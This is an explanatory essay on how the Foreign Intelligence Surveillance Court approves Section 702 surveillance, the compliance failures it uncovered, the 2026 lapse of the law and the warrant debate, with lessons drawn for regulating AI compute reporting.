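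I think approval rates should carry little weight as evidence for or against the FISC. The four flawed Page applications would have counted as approvals, just as four perfect ones would. More useful measures are how often a court changes what the government asks for, how long it spends on review, and what auditors find when they compare the applications with the files. By those measures, the FISC seems fairly good at catching legal defects visible in an application, and poor at catching facts that are wrong or missing.

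### An order needs a suspect

All of these cases, good and bad, began with a suspicion about someone, whereas a routine compute report would be triggered only by usage above a set threshold. If a company rented thousands of chips to simulate the weather, nothing would suggest that it worked for a foreign power or had broken any law, so a judge applying Title I would have to deny the application.

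FISA also has a separate provision for business records, which looks closer to what a compute scheme needs. The government must base each application on a specific search term, such as a person, an account or an address. The court approved three applications in 2025, all with modifications. According to ODNI, the information collected under the provision that year involved 268,369 unique identifiers, so an individual order can still cover many people. But the government must know what to ask for, and "every customer above 10^26 operations" describes a category whose members officials would not know until the providers identified them.

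Congress could create a new kind of order that required a judge to find only probable cause that a particular customer had crossed the compute threshold. The best evidence would be the provider's usage records, which are a large part of what the scheme is meant to collect. Officials would therefore need much of the report before they could apply for permission to receive it.

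## How a court approves a year of Section 702 surveillance

Once a year, the government asks the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve the kinds of intelligence it wants to collect under Section 702 and the rules for collecting it. It doesn't have to give the court any facts about a particular person. The March 2026 approval has kept collection going since the law lapsed in June, but the opinion behind it is still secret, and EPIC has sued to obtain it. The latest full renewal that the public can read is in the court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025).

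### What the government submits

On January 17, 2025, the Justice Department filed three certifications with the court. In a certification, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence state what foreign intelligence the agencies may collect for up to a year. These three covered foreign governments, international terrorism, and the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

The two officials also swear that the collection will stay within limits set by Congress. Agencies may not deliberately target anyone in the United States, or an American anywhere in the world. They may not target a foreigner abroad as a pretext for reading the messages of a particular person in the United States. They also may not collect messages sent only between people known to be in the country, or messages that merely mention a target.

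The government submitted the certifications with ten sets of rules and sworn statements from the heads of the four agencies that would use the information (the NSA, the FBI, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center). All four agencies have minimization procedures and querying procedures. The NSA and the FBI also have targeting procedures, because only they collect the information.

Suppose an NSA analyst learns of a broker in Dubai who seems to be buying centrifuge parts for another country's secret nuclear program. The broker often writes to an American supplier in Ohio, who may not know what the parts are for.

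The targeting procedures set out what the analyst must establish before collecting the broker's email. The minimization procedures govern how agencies handle the supplier's half of the conversation. The FBI, for instance, generally has to delete unreviewed raw messages within five years of the certification's expiry. An agency that writes a report on the broker will normally call the supplier "a U.S. person" unless readers need her name to understand the intelligence.

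The querying procedures apply if an officer later wants to search the collected messages for the supplier's name. The officer needs a specific factual basis for expecting the search to find foreign intelligence. At the FBI, a supervisor or lawyer must usually approve the search first, and at the NSA a lawyer must approve any such search of message contents. No judge is involved, although Congress has argued for years about whether to require a warrant for these searches.

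### What the judge examines

The judge first checks that the certifications are complete. In about three of the opinion's 56 pages, the judge confirmed that the officials had signed under oath, made each required statement and attached the right documents. The judge did not investigate whether the statements were true.

The judge reviews the rules more closely, asking whether the targeting procedures are reasonably designed to limit collection to people believed to be abroad and to keep out purely domestic messages. In 2025 the judge answered this in one paragraph, because the same judge had approved identical procedures the previous September. The minimization procedures must limit what agencies keep and share about Americans, as far as the need for foreign intelligence allows.

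The judge then turns to the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. It protects the supplier in Ohio but not foreigners abroad, such as the broker. The court holds that foreign intelligence collection of this kind falls under an exception to the warrant requirement, so the judge only has to decide whether the program is reasonable, by weighing the intrusion on Americans' privacy against the government's need for the information. The court treats searches for Americans' names as part of the whole program and doesn't require a separate constitutional justification for each one.

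Finally, the judge considers whether agencies are likely to follow the rules, mainly by looking at how well they followed the previous rules. The government must notify the court of every violation it identifies, and also files quarterly reports. This compliance review took up about 16 pages, far more than the check of the certifications.

The court appointed two outside lawyers, Amy Jeffress and Winston Kirby Mayo, as *amici curiae* to help the judge. They advised that the latest changes to the rules raised no legal concerns. Their involvement makes the yearly review less one-sided than most applications for individual orders, though they work from the government's account of its own program.

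If the package meets the legal requirements, the judge must approve it. If it doesn't, the government can either correct the problem within 30 days or stop (or not start) the collection. In 2025 the judge approved all three certifications on March 18, the last day the law allowed, and added 18 requirements, most of them for reports to the court.

### From the approval to one person's email

With the court's approval, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence can send communications companies directives to help with the surveillance. The court doesn't approve each directive. A company can challenge a directive before the FISC, and the government can ask the court to enforce it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court can hold a company in contempt for disobeying an enforcement order. Yahoo fought directives issued under Section 702's short-lived predecessor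 and lost in both the FISC and its appeals court in 2008.

To collect the broker's email, an NSA analyst must reasonably assess that the broker is a foreigner outside the United States and is likely to have, receive or send foreign intelligence on an approved topic. The analyst must base this assessment on facts about the broker and explain it in writing. The analyst doesn't need probable cause or evidence that the broker works for a foreign power, and no judge reads the explanation before collection begins.

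The agency then "tasks" the broker's email address, which means entering it as a selector so that a company hands over his messages. Analysts review the messages and must remove the address if it isn't producing foreign intelligence. If the broker turns out to be an American, or flies to Ohio to meet his supplier, the NSA must stop collecting without delay. It then has five business days to report the matter to the Justice Department and ODNI.

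Justice Department lawyers later review every NSA targeting decision, as ODNI explains. They report any violations they find to the court and Congress, including cases where the NSA had too little reason to expect intelligence from a foreign target. The court can then order a remedy, such as deleting the messages.

This division of labor leaves the judge with a limited role in individual decisions.

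| Decision | Who makes it | The court's part |
|---|---|---|
| What topics to collect on | Attorney General and Director of National Intelligence | Approves or refuses each certification |
| What rules to follow | Attorney General, after consulting the Director | Reviews the text and past compliance, and can require changes |
| Which companies must help | Attorney General and Director | Rules only if there is a dispute |
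| Whom to target | Agency analysts | None beforehand; learns of identified violations later |
| Whether to search for an American | Agency officers, often with a lawyer's or supervisor's approval | None beforehand; learns of identified violations later |

So the court does not decide who is targeted, though the judge does see some names, because two of the 2025 certifications came with an exhibit identifying "targeted individuals and entities". The public version of the opinion omits those exhibits, but an older list suggests how broad they can be. In 2014, *The Washington Post* published a leaked 2010 certification that listed 193 countries as valid subjects of intelligence. Approving a list that broad does almost nothing to determine whose email the NSA will read.

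### Three orders and 349,823 targets

ODNI estimated that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, 20 percent more than its estimate for 2024 and 30 percent more than its estimate for 2023. The court issued three orders on certifications in 2025, one of them a refusal.

A target can be a person or a group. The agencies count a person once if they know that person uses several selectors, but they count each selector separately until they can link it to others. The estimate therefore probably overstates the number of people targeted. It also leaves out everyone who wrote to the targets, such as the supplier in Ohio.

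Judges could properly approve targets one by one only if there were many more judges or many fewer targets. Utah judges spent a median of three minutes on a warrant application. If each target got three minutes a year, the total would be about 17,500 hours, or almost 1,600 hours for each of the FISC's eleven judges. That is most of a working year, on top of their other cases, for a level of review that looked inadequate in Utah.

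The Justice Department's review of every targeting decision may also be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The number of new decisions each year isn't public, but if half of the 2025 targets were new, reviewers would have had to check about 700 explanations every working day. They can't have spent long on each one unless the team is very large.

### The fourth topic

In April 2024, Congress widened the legal definition of foreign intelligence to include the international production, distribution and financing of drugs that cause overdose deaths. The government then asked the court to approve a fourth certification, on counternarcotics. The judge refused on February 20, 2025.

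The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court explained in its March opinion how the counternarcotics certification differed from the older ones. Two of the older certifications and part of the third concern foreign powers and their agents, but a counternarcotics target needs no connection to a foreign power, and some of the government's own examples expressly had none. The NSA could target any foreigner abroad whom it expected to have information about the international trade in the listed drugs, even a fairly minor participant. The judge thought it "virtually guaranteed" that many of the messages collected would not be foreign intelligence, and that many of those might concern Americans.

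The refusal depended on two phrases in the statute. Information about a foreigner counts as foreign intelligence if it "relates to" the country's ability to protect itself against a listed threat, but information about an American must be "necessary to" that ability. A broad search for drug traffickers will pick up many messages that meet only the first test. For example, if an American buys a small amount of cocaine from a target, their messages might relate to the fight against international trafficking without being necessary to it.

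The government argued that its rules already included the stricter test, because they referred to the legal definition. The judge wanted the rules to state the test explicitly and explain how to apply it, so that officers wouldn't search for Americans without good reason. The judge was also concerned about agencies passing evidence of ordinary drug crimes to the police. The government amended its rules, and the court approved the certification on April 9. Only the CIA and the NSA may receive the raw messages.

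The refusal improved protections for Americans but did not reduce the range of people the NSA could target. The judge had accepted that range even in February, because "relates to" is a broad phrase and the court defers to the executive branch on what helps to fight trafficking. Refusing was also easier than it would be at a yearly renewal, because there was no existing collection to shut down.

### Which companies must help

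Congress made another change in 2024 that is more directly relevant to the computing industry. Section 702 directives could already go to telephone companies, email services, cloud providers and other communications companies with access to people's messages. The new law widened the last of these categories to include service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores messages, or could be used to.

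The change followed a case the government lost. In 2022, the FISC held that a company challenging a directive didn't fit the old definition, and the appeals court agreed the next year. Both courts kept the company's identity and business secret, but Charlie Savage reported in *The New York Times* in April 2024 that the dispute concerned a data center for cloud computing.

In many data centers, the operator supplies floor space, electricity and cooling, and customers install their own servers. The operator may have no way to log in to those servers, but its staff can physically reach them. Such an operator could argue under the old wording that it had no access to anyone's messages, but the new wording requires only access to the servers.

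Critics pointed out that the same words could cover a company that repairs office routers or cleans a server room. Congress exempted hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants, but not ordinary offices. The Justice Department promised in April 2024 to use the new definition only for the type of provider involved in the court case. That is a policy, so a later administration could drop it without asking Congress. One of the bills to revive Section 702 would narrow the definition, according to the Congressional Research Service, while another would renew the law unchanged.

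A data center full of AI chips would probably meet the definition, since its storage and network equipment could carry communications even if its customers used it only to train models. The directive could require the operator to help collect the communications of foreigners whom an agency had already selected, but it could not make the operator report who was training what. It might also yield little if the customer had encrypted the data. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) notes that a provider can't hand over a readable version of data it can't decrypt.

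But the two kinds of duty would fall on many of the same companies. The 2024 change is a warning to anyone drafting a compute-reporting law. A few new words in a definition brought a whole class of businesses under the statute, and the public still can't read the full court decisions that prompted the change.

### The case against approving a program

Laura Donohue, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued in a 2015 article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy* that the agencies had used the freedom Section 702 gave them to avoid the restrictions in FISA. She pointed out that much depends on how an agency interprets its own rules. The NSA's procedures let analysts presume that a person was foreign unless they had information to the contrary, and let them collect messages that only mentioned a target's address. A judge who approves such procedures also approves the surveillance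 that results from them, without reviewing the individual people affected.

Congress has since banned the collection of messages that only mention a target, but the objection about interpretation still applies, as the drug certification shows. After the court approved the amended 2024 certifications, the government explained how broadly it read the new definition of foreign intelligence. The judge acknowledged in March 2025 that their criteria for drug-related targeting were broader than they had appeared on paper. The government disclosed its reading because it had applied for a separate drug certification, and the judge might otherwise have taken longer to learn of it.

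Margo Schlanger, a University of Michigan law professor who once ran the civil rights office at the Department of Homeland Security, made a different criticism the same year. She used "intelligence legalism" to describe a system that protects privacy through detailed legal rules, some court enforcement, and a large role for agency lawyers. She accepted that agencies took the rules seriously, but worried that lawyers and judges ask whether surveillance is legal, which crowds out the question of whether it is a good idea. Court approval can also make a program look more legitimate, so politicians feel less need to change it.

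The drug certification fits her description well. The judge asked whether the rules applied the word "necessary" correctly, and got them changed. He or she weighed the value of reading minor foreign drug dealers' messages against the intrusion on Americans only as part of a legal balancing test, and called the government's interest "compelling". A court can't do much more than that under Section 702, because Congress never asked it to decide whether the program was wise.

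The most consequential criticism came from the EU Court of Justice. EU law allows companies to send personal data freely to another country only if that country protects it to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. In July 2020, in a case known as *Schrems II*, the court struck down the agreement that thousands of companies had relied on to send data to the United States. One reason was that the judges found the FISC checks whether surveillance programs aim to acquire foreign intelligence, but not whether the agencies have targeted individuals properly. The judges also found no clear limits on the surveillance of foreigners, and no court where Europeans could effectively challenge it.

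The finding about the FISC is correct for decisions made before collection starts. It is less accurate about what happens afterwards, because the Justice Department must report targeting errors to the FISC even when the target is a foreigner abroad. But the government can only report the mistakes it finds, and it does not tell the foreigner about them.

### The case for it

Daphna Renan, a Harvard law professor, argued in the *Stanford Law Review* in 2016 that reviewing searches one at a time misses much of what matters about modern surveillance. Fourth Amendment law developed around single encounters, such as an officer searching a suspect's house, but surveillance programs run continuously and their effects accumulate. An agency may lawfully collect information for one purpose, combine it with other data, and share it with a second agency that uses it for something else. Each step may look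 reasonable by itself, so to judge the total effect, a reviewer has to look at the whole program and the policies that govern it.

A judge reviewing an individual application to surveil the Dubai broker would learn a lot about him but nothing about the other 349,822 targets. That judge couldn't know how often analysts wrongly conclude that someone is abroad, or how often officers search for Americans without good reason. The FISC gets figures on both. It can also protect more people than a judge who refuses one warrant, because it can order a change that applies to every future case.

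Christopher Slobogin of Vanderbilt University reached a similar conclusion about policing, also in 2016. He examined programs such as checkpoints and camera networks, which affect large numbers of people whom the police have no reason to suspect, so requiring individual suspicion makes little sense. Slobogin would treat these programs like the rules of any other government agency. A legislature would have to authorize them, and the police would have to publish their plans, take public comments, explain their reasons and apply the programs evenly.

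Neither professor was defending Section 702 as it stands, and the program only partly meets Slobogin's conditions. Congress authorized it, but the public can't comment on the procedures before they take effect and sees them only months later, with parts blacked out. The program targets foreigners, who can't vote in American elections and so have little political power to limit it. Compute reporting could meet his conditions more easily. The Commerce Department published both of its 2024 proposals for comment, and large American technology companies can readily make themselves heard.

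The government defends the yearly review as covering much more than documents. ODNI stresses that the court examines how agencies apply their procedures throughout the year, and can limit or end their authority if it is dissatisfied. The 2025 opinion partly supports this claim. For example, the NSA had been searching Section 702 messages with identifiers it had selected under a presidential order that defines foreign intelligence more broadly. The government told the court in December 2024 that it had reviewed the searches and found them lawful. The judge replied that the information provided didn't fully support that conclusion, and demanded more.

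The judge had to know more than the procedures to have that argument with the government, but renewed approval before getting the answer. On this evidence, the "paperwork" criticism is fair about how the court handles the certifications but too strong for the review as a whole. The court's influence comes mainly from its power to require changes and its knowledge of past compliance, most of which comes from the agencies and the Justice Department.

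### Europe's second look

The United States responded to *Schrems II* in October 2022 with an executive order that limited surveillance of foreigners and let people in approved countries complain about it. The new Data Protection Review Court, which is part of the executive branch despite its name, can examine these complaints and issue binding decisions. The European Commission accepted the changes in July 2023 and allowed data to flow freely to the United States again.

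Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision. He argued that the new Data Protection Review Court wasn't independent, and that American agencies could collect Europeans' data in bulk without prior approval from a court or other independent authority. The General Court ruled against him on September 3, 2025. It held that *Schrems II* does not require independent approval before bulk collection begins, as long as a court can review the collection afterwards, and found that the Data Protection Review Court provides that review.

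Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, in October 2025. The General Court had assessed the American safeguards as they stood in 2023, when the Commission made its decision, so its ruling did not settle whether later changes in Washington had weakened them.

The ruling dealt with bulk collection, which Section 702 doesn't allow, but its reasoning is relevant to any scheme that skips individual approval. If the ruling is upheld on appeal, EU law will accept a foreign program with no independent approval in advance, provided that affected people can complain afterward. A compute-reporting scheme could offer this fairly cheaply. The weather company from the earlier example would benefit more from a body that could order its record deleted than from a judge approving rules it had never heard of. But to use such a body, the company would need to know it had been reported,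 or at least be able to complain without proving it, as Europeans can under the American system.

### No analyst chooses the customer

Section 702 is an imperfect model for compute reporting because, despite its scale, it requires a separate decision about each target. An analyst had to write down a reason for choosing the Dubai broker. The Justice Department can check that reason against the facts, and if it was a bad one, the NSA can stop collecting and delete what it has.

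A compute-reporting rule covers everyone above a threshold, such as 10^26 operations for a training run, without anyone deciding that a particular customer deserves attention. If a provider reported the weather company by mistake, an auditor could check how the provider had measured and classified the work, but there would be no written suspicion to check.

The FISC judge in 2007 objected that a general finding about terrorist groups couldn't restrain the NSA's choice of telephone numbers. A precise compute threshold avoids most of this problem because it gives officials little discretion over which companies must report. They can't leave out a friendly company or add one whose owner has criticized the government. They would regain some of that discretion if the rule were vague, like the 2024 proposal for cloud providers, or if it let them ask each company any follow-up questions they liked.

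The approver's decision would also matter more than the FISC's does. After the FISC approves a certification, an analyst still has to justify each target before surveillance of that person begins. An approver who accepted a compute threshold would make every customer above it reportable at once, including those nobody has reason to suspect, so the rule alone would have to justify collecting their information.

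## What yearly review of Section 702 caught and missed

The FISC has reviewed Section 702 almost every year since 2008. Its published opinions describe violations that affected thousands or even millions of messages, and some went on for years before a judge heard about them. The judges nearly always approved the program anyway, usually after the government changed its rules or promised to report back. The opinions are therefore good evidence of how well program approval works, although they cover only the violations that somebody found.

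### Domestic messages in 2011

The NSA collects messages under Section 702 in two ways. Email companies can hand over what a target sends and receives, or telecommunications companies can help the NSA pick messages out of the traffic crossing their networks. The second method is called "upstream" collection. Until 2017, the NSA used it to collect not only messages to or from a target but also messages that merely mentioned the target's email address, a practice called "about" collection.

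The NSA's equipment couldn't always separate one message from another. When somebody opens a webmail inbox, for example, a dozen messages may travel across the network as one bundle. If one of them mentioned the Dubai broker's address, the NSA would collect all twelve, including any between two people in Ohio about a school play.

Judges had approved the program since 2008, believing that the NSA was collecting individual messages. In May 2011, the government told the court that the NSA was also collecting bundles of messages. Judge John Bates, then the court's presiding judge, wanted to know how many domestic messages the bundles contained, so NSA analysts checked a sample of about 50,000 "transactions" (single messages or bundles) by hand. The sample came from the more than 13.25 million transactions that the NSA had collected upstream in the first half of 2011, according to emptywheel's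 timeline of the case, *The 2011 Disclosures*.

Based on the sample, Bates estimated that the NSA was collecting between 2,000 and 10,000 bundles a year with at least one purely domestic message. The true number could have been higher, because the analysts couldn't determine the contents of 224 bundles. The NSA was also collecting single domestic messages that mentioned a target. It gave no estimate for these, arguing that they should be no more common than the domestic bundles, so Bates made his own estimate of as many as 46,000 a year.

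The two upper estimates total 56,000 a year, or about 0.2 percent of upstream transactions. These estimates have held up better than the opinion's more famous figures, which split the NSA's total collection between upstream and the email companies. Savage (2017), in *Don't cite the Prism v. Upstream collection numbers*, advised specialists to stop using the latter.

On October 3, 2011, Bates ruled that the NSA's handling of the bundles violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. He also complained that the government had admitted, for the third time in less than three years, to substantially misrepresenting the scope of a major collection program. He gave the government 30 days to correct the faults, according to Lawfare.

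The NSA was allowed to keep collecting the bundles during those 30 days, and it did so without a break while the government corrected the faults. Its new rules took effect on October 31 and, as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court later explained, restricted access to the parts of the collection most likely to contain domestic messages. They also cut the time the NSA could keep upstream messages from five years to two, and barred analysts from searching those messages for Americans. In November the court found that the government had corrected the faults.

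### The end of "about" collection

NSA analysts then broke the new ban on searching upstream messages for Americans. On October 24, 2016, the government told the court that these violations were much more frequent than it had previously reported. The NSA's inspector general and compliance office had both found violations, but the government had not mentioned their reviews at a hearing on October 4. Judge Rosemary Collyer blamed the omission on an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA and called the matter a very serious Fourth Amendment issue.

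The cause was partly bad software design. Some NSA systems searched several databases at once, and analysts looking for an American had to exclude the upstream messages themselves, which they often forgot to do.

Collyer twice extended the deadline for her decision on the government's pending certifications, which left the previous year's approval in force while the NSA looked for a solution. The NSA didn't find one it trusted, and in March 2017 the government proposed to give up "about" collection. On April 26 Collyer approved the program without it. The NSA also said it would delete most of the upstream internet messages it already held.

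Congress put the ban into law in 2018 but let the government ask to restart the collection. In 2024 Congress removed that option. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court still checks compliance with the ban. In March 2025 it required quarterly reports on one classified type of collection, including how the government monitors compliance and what the monitoring has found.

This is the clearest case of yearly review helping to end a form of surveillance. Collyer withheld her approval, which made the NSA either fix the problem or give up the collection, though she never ordered it to stop. By then "about" collection had run under Section 702 for almost nine years, and analysts had been able to break the search ban for roughly five.

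### The FBI's searches for Americans

For years, many FBI employees ignored or misunderstood the rule that a search, or "query", of collected messages needs a specific factual basis. In March 2017, for instance, the FBI went against its lawyers' advice and searched for more than 70,000 email addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers of people with access to its buildings.

The following year the government asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve new FBI procedures, and in October 2018 the court did so only in part. Congress had required the FBI that January to keep a separate record of its searches for Americans, but the FBI was not doing so, and its agents did not have to write down why they ran the searches. The government appealed and, as Lawfare explains, the review court agreed that the FBI's record-keeping broke the law but left the question of written reasons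 open.

The FBI rewrote its procedures, and the court approved them in September 2019, almost 18 months after the government's first submission. Collection continued throughout.

The FBI continued to make improper searches after the rules were improved. One analyst searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, on the theory that foreigners were trying to influence the campaign. Justice Department reviewers later found that only eight of the search terms met the standard. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described such failures at length in April 2022 but still found that the FBI's procedures, "as written and as likely to be implemented," satisfied the law. By then the FBI required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches and had begun to change its software so that a search included Section 702 messages only if the agent chose to include them.

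After these changes, the number of searches fell sharply. The figures below include every FBI search for an American that the government counted, proper or not. The first figure comes from *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* and the others from ODNI. Each period runs from December to November.

| Year ending in November | FBI searches for Americans | Change from the year before |
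|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | |
| 2023 | 57,094 | down 52 percent |
| 2024 | 5,518 | down 90 percent |
| 2025 | 7,413 | up 34 percent |

The biggest fall came before the table begins. The total for 2021 was almost three million, much of it from one investigation into foreign hackers. ODNI attributes the low recent numbers largely to technical and policy controls, and to agents' caution about a law Congress passed in April 2024.

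The 2024 law put the FBI's internal approval rules for these searches into statute. It also bans most searches meant only to find evidence of a crime, and requires the Justice Department to audit every search for an American within 180 days. FBI staff must also take training on searches every year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*.

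The counting method also affects these totals. The FBI counts each search term once a year, however many times agents use it, so ten searches for the same email address add one to the total. But if one term in a batch of 50 is for an American, the FBI counts all 50 as searches for Americans. ODNI says the FBI has used this method for every figure in the table, so the method alone can't explain the fall.

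The error rate seems to have improved too. About 1.8 percent of the searches the Justice Department had reviewed before the court's April 2023 opinion broke the standard. The rate rose to 4.2 percent in the April 2024 opinion, when, according to a case summary by Blakeway-Phillips (2025), some FBI staff were repeatedly misapplying the standard. It was 0.9 percent in March 2025, though 11.6 percent in one FBI division. A separate audit of 4,732 searches for Americans under the new law found 31 violations, or about 0.7 percent.

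If those rates applied to all the FBI's searches for Americans, the number of improper searches would have fallen from roughly 2,100 in 2022 to about 50 in 2025. This estimate is rough because reviewers didn't choose a random sample of the whole FBI. But it would be a large improvement, and the court helped bring it about by asking for figures every year. However, the counts and audits left out some searches.

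### A filter that kept no proper records

Suppose the FBI was investigating the Dubai broker and had his messages on file. An agent who wanted to search them for the supplier in Ohio would have to record a reason and get approval. But the FBI's system also had an "advanced filter function" that let an agent open the broker's messages, see a list of everyone who had corresponded with him, and click on the supplier's name to read her messages. The list might also show how many times she appeared.

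Using the filter produced the same result as a search, but the FBI did not treat it as one. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, reports in its briefing *FISA Section 702* (2026) that agents did not record their reasons for using the filter or get the required approvals, and that nobody counted or audited its use. According to the briefing, Justice Department overseers learned of the filter in August 2024.

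The court mentioned the filter in a footnote that September and ordered the government to report on whether using it counted as searching. On February 7, 2025, the Justice Department reported that it did. The department had no access to historical data, so it could not tell whether the searches had followed the rules. It was still working with the FBI to find out whether any records existed. The FBI switched the filter off at the department's direction and promised that, if it switched the filter back on, it would notify the court and explain how it would comply with the rules.

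The judge dealt with all this in about a page of the March 2025 opinion, imposed no penalty, and approved the program for another year. The opinion doesn't give the date the FBI started using the filter, so the official count for 2024 is too low by an unknown amount, and the low error rates apply only to searches the FBI recorded.

The same opinion describes two other faults that lasted a long time or that the court learned about late. In one, a coding error in a November 2020 FBI software update stopped the automatic deletion of emails and chats without attachments. The FBI wrongly kept 72,391,011 items, some of them collected under individual FISA orders rather than Section 702. Its staff opened 130,514 items after they should have been deleted and shared information from them 193 times. By December 2024 the FBI had deleted all but 380.

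The NSA was slow to report targets who turned out to be American or in the United States. After it moved to new reporting software in August 2024, late notices rose from 63 in one three-month period to 889 in the next, with an average delay of about 11 business days. The government said the NSA had still stopped collecting on those targets on time. The judge ordered updates every 90 days.

### The secret opinion of March 2026

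On March 17, 2026, the court approved Section 702 for another year and objected to more filtering tools. The opinion is still secret, so most of what the public knows about it comes from unnamed officials.

The best evidence, unclassified government talking points that Nextgov obtained, confirms that the court found that the government's approach to certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies". The government had until April 16 to correct the problem or appeal.

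The details are less certain. Nextgov's source said the judge was concerned about filters that the FBI, the NSA and other agencies use on raw messages. *The New York Times* reported that the agencies would have to redesign the filters. By its account, the judge reasoned that narrowing a foreign target's messages to those involving one American amounts to a search for that American, so stricter rules apply. Nextgov could not independently confirm this account.

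If the reports are right, the FBI had switched off one filter but kept using another that did much the same thing. The Brennan Center, relying on reports in the *Times* and *The Washington Post*, says the second tool seemed to have the Justice Department's approval. It concludes that the 2025 counts for the FBI, the NSA and the CIA are incomplete, which would include the FBI's 7,413 searches in the table above.

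The Justice Department then decided to appeal, according to an unnamed source cited in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026). No ruling on that appeal appears to be public.

By law, the government must review significant FISC opinions and publish as much of them as it can within 180 days. For this opinion, the deadline was September 13. Baratta (2026) reported later that month in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the administration had missed it. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by November 6, according to *Senators* (2026), a VPN review site's summary of reporting by *WIRED*. EPIC requested the opinion in October and filed its lawsuit on November 24.

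The delay matters because Congress has spent the year deciding whether to renew Section 702, and the opinion is the most recent judicial account of how agencies use it. In the spring, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for its release within 15 days. Voters have not read it, though members of Congress with access to classified material may have.

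### A lapsed law and a live program

Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026. Congress postponed the date but could not agree on a longer renewal, and the law lapsed on June 12.

Surveillance continued because of a transition rule in the 2008 act that created Section 702. The Congressional Research Service explains that the rule keeps any existing order, authorization or directive in effect until its own expiry date. The court's March approval was for a year, so the program can run until March 17, 2027. Until then, the old law still governs the surveillance and the court still supervises it. The agencies can presumably add new targets too, because a certification covers topics and not a fixed list of people.

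Communications companies might have used the lapse to justify no longer helping. In 2024, when the law was also close to expiring, two companies privately warned the government that they would stop, even though the FISC had already approved another year of the program. But the transition rule preserves both the companies' duties and their legal immunity. In 2008, after Section 702's predecessor expired, the court also ruled that it could still enforce directives issued under the old law.

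So a court approval can outlast the law behind it by many months. For companies and surveillance targets, June 12 changed very little.

After March 17, the government would generally have to rely on individual orders. In June, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Surveillance under such an order might have no yearly court approval.

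In November, the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to attach it to the annual defense bill before the new Congress takes office in January. More than 25 civil society groups objected on November 12 that this would avoid a proper debate and vote.

The timing matters because Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and many of them want tighter limits. But Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants to renew the law now. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes him warning that the next Congress would pass "a very different 702". Sledge reports that Senator Mark Warner is also pushing for a vote this year. As of early December, Congress had not renewed the law or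 decided whether to include renewal in the defense bill.

### Should a judge approve searches for Americans?

The main dispute over renewal is whether the government should need a court's permission to search messages collected under Section 702 for information about an American. Requiring permission would combine program approval for the collection with individual approval for its most sensitive use. The FISC did something similar when it approved searches of the NSA's telephone records one number at a time.

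The leading case concerns Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent US resident. The FBI arrested him in September 2011 as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan, and he pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. He was serving his sentence when the government revealed that some of its evidence came from Section 702 surveillance. A judge let him withdraw his plea but refused to exclude the evidence. He pleaded guilty again and appealed.

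In 2019 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the government could lawfully collect a defendant's messages without a warrant while targeting a foreigner abroad. But it held that searching those messages for information about an American must be separately reasonable under the Fourth Amendment. It compared this to searching an arrested person's phone, which police need a warrant to do even if they took the phone lawfully. The judges did not know enough about the searches to rule on them, so they sent the case back to the lower court.

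The trial court found in early 2025 that such searches normally require a warrant. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) describes this as the first ruling of its kind. The court accepted that an exception for foreign intelligence might apply when getting a warrant would delay urgent work. But the FBI had run searches on Hasbajrami over many months, and the judge found it "simply inconceivable" that a warrant would have frustrated the FBI's aims.

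The court still allowed the evidence against Hasbajrami, because the agents had followed rules that the FISC had approved and could not have known in 2011 that they needed a warrant. FISC approval therefore let prosecutors use evidence from a search that another court found unconstitutional. Hasbajrami's second appeal was pending in March 2026.

The FISC disagrees with the trial court. It judged the program as a whole and held in 2024 that the agencies' procedures satisfied the Fourth Amendment without a warrant for each search. George Croner, a former NSA lawyer who has often defended Section 702 in writing, argues that looking through lawfully collected information is not a new search and that a warrant requirement would be unworkable.

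In September 2023, all five members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board wanted Congress to renew Section 702, but they split three to two on whether agencies should need the FISC's approval before reading the results of searches for Americans. The majority thought the government had shown little evidence that these searches were especially valuable, and recommended requiring approval. For most searches, the judge would decide only whether the search was reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. Agency staff already apply that test, and it is easier to meet than probable cause. The majority also allowed exceptions for emergencies and for people who consented.

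The two dissenting members, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, argued that even this would make the searches too slow to be useful against attacks in the United States. They preferred to strengthen the FBI's internal rules, and Congress mostly took that approach in 2024.

The Brennan Center sees the filters as proof that internal rules don't work. It wants agencies to get a warrant or an individual FISA order before they access Americans' messages. ODNI replies that a search for an American is often an early step in assessing a threat, when officials may not yet have probable cause. Others defend the current rules by pointing out that malicious searches are rare.

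ODNI reported that in 2025, 3,934 of the FBI's search terms, just over half the total, concerned Americans who were targets or subjects of its investigations. In those cases, the FBI would usually have had some facts to show a judge. The FBI used another 786 mainly to protect Americans, such as possible victims of hacking. It would have no probable cause against a victim, though it could often ask for consent.

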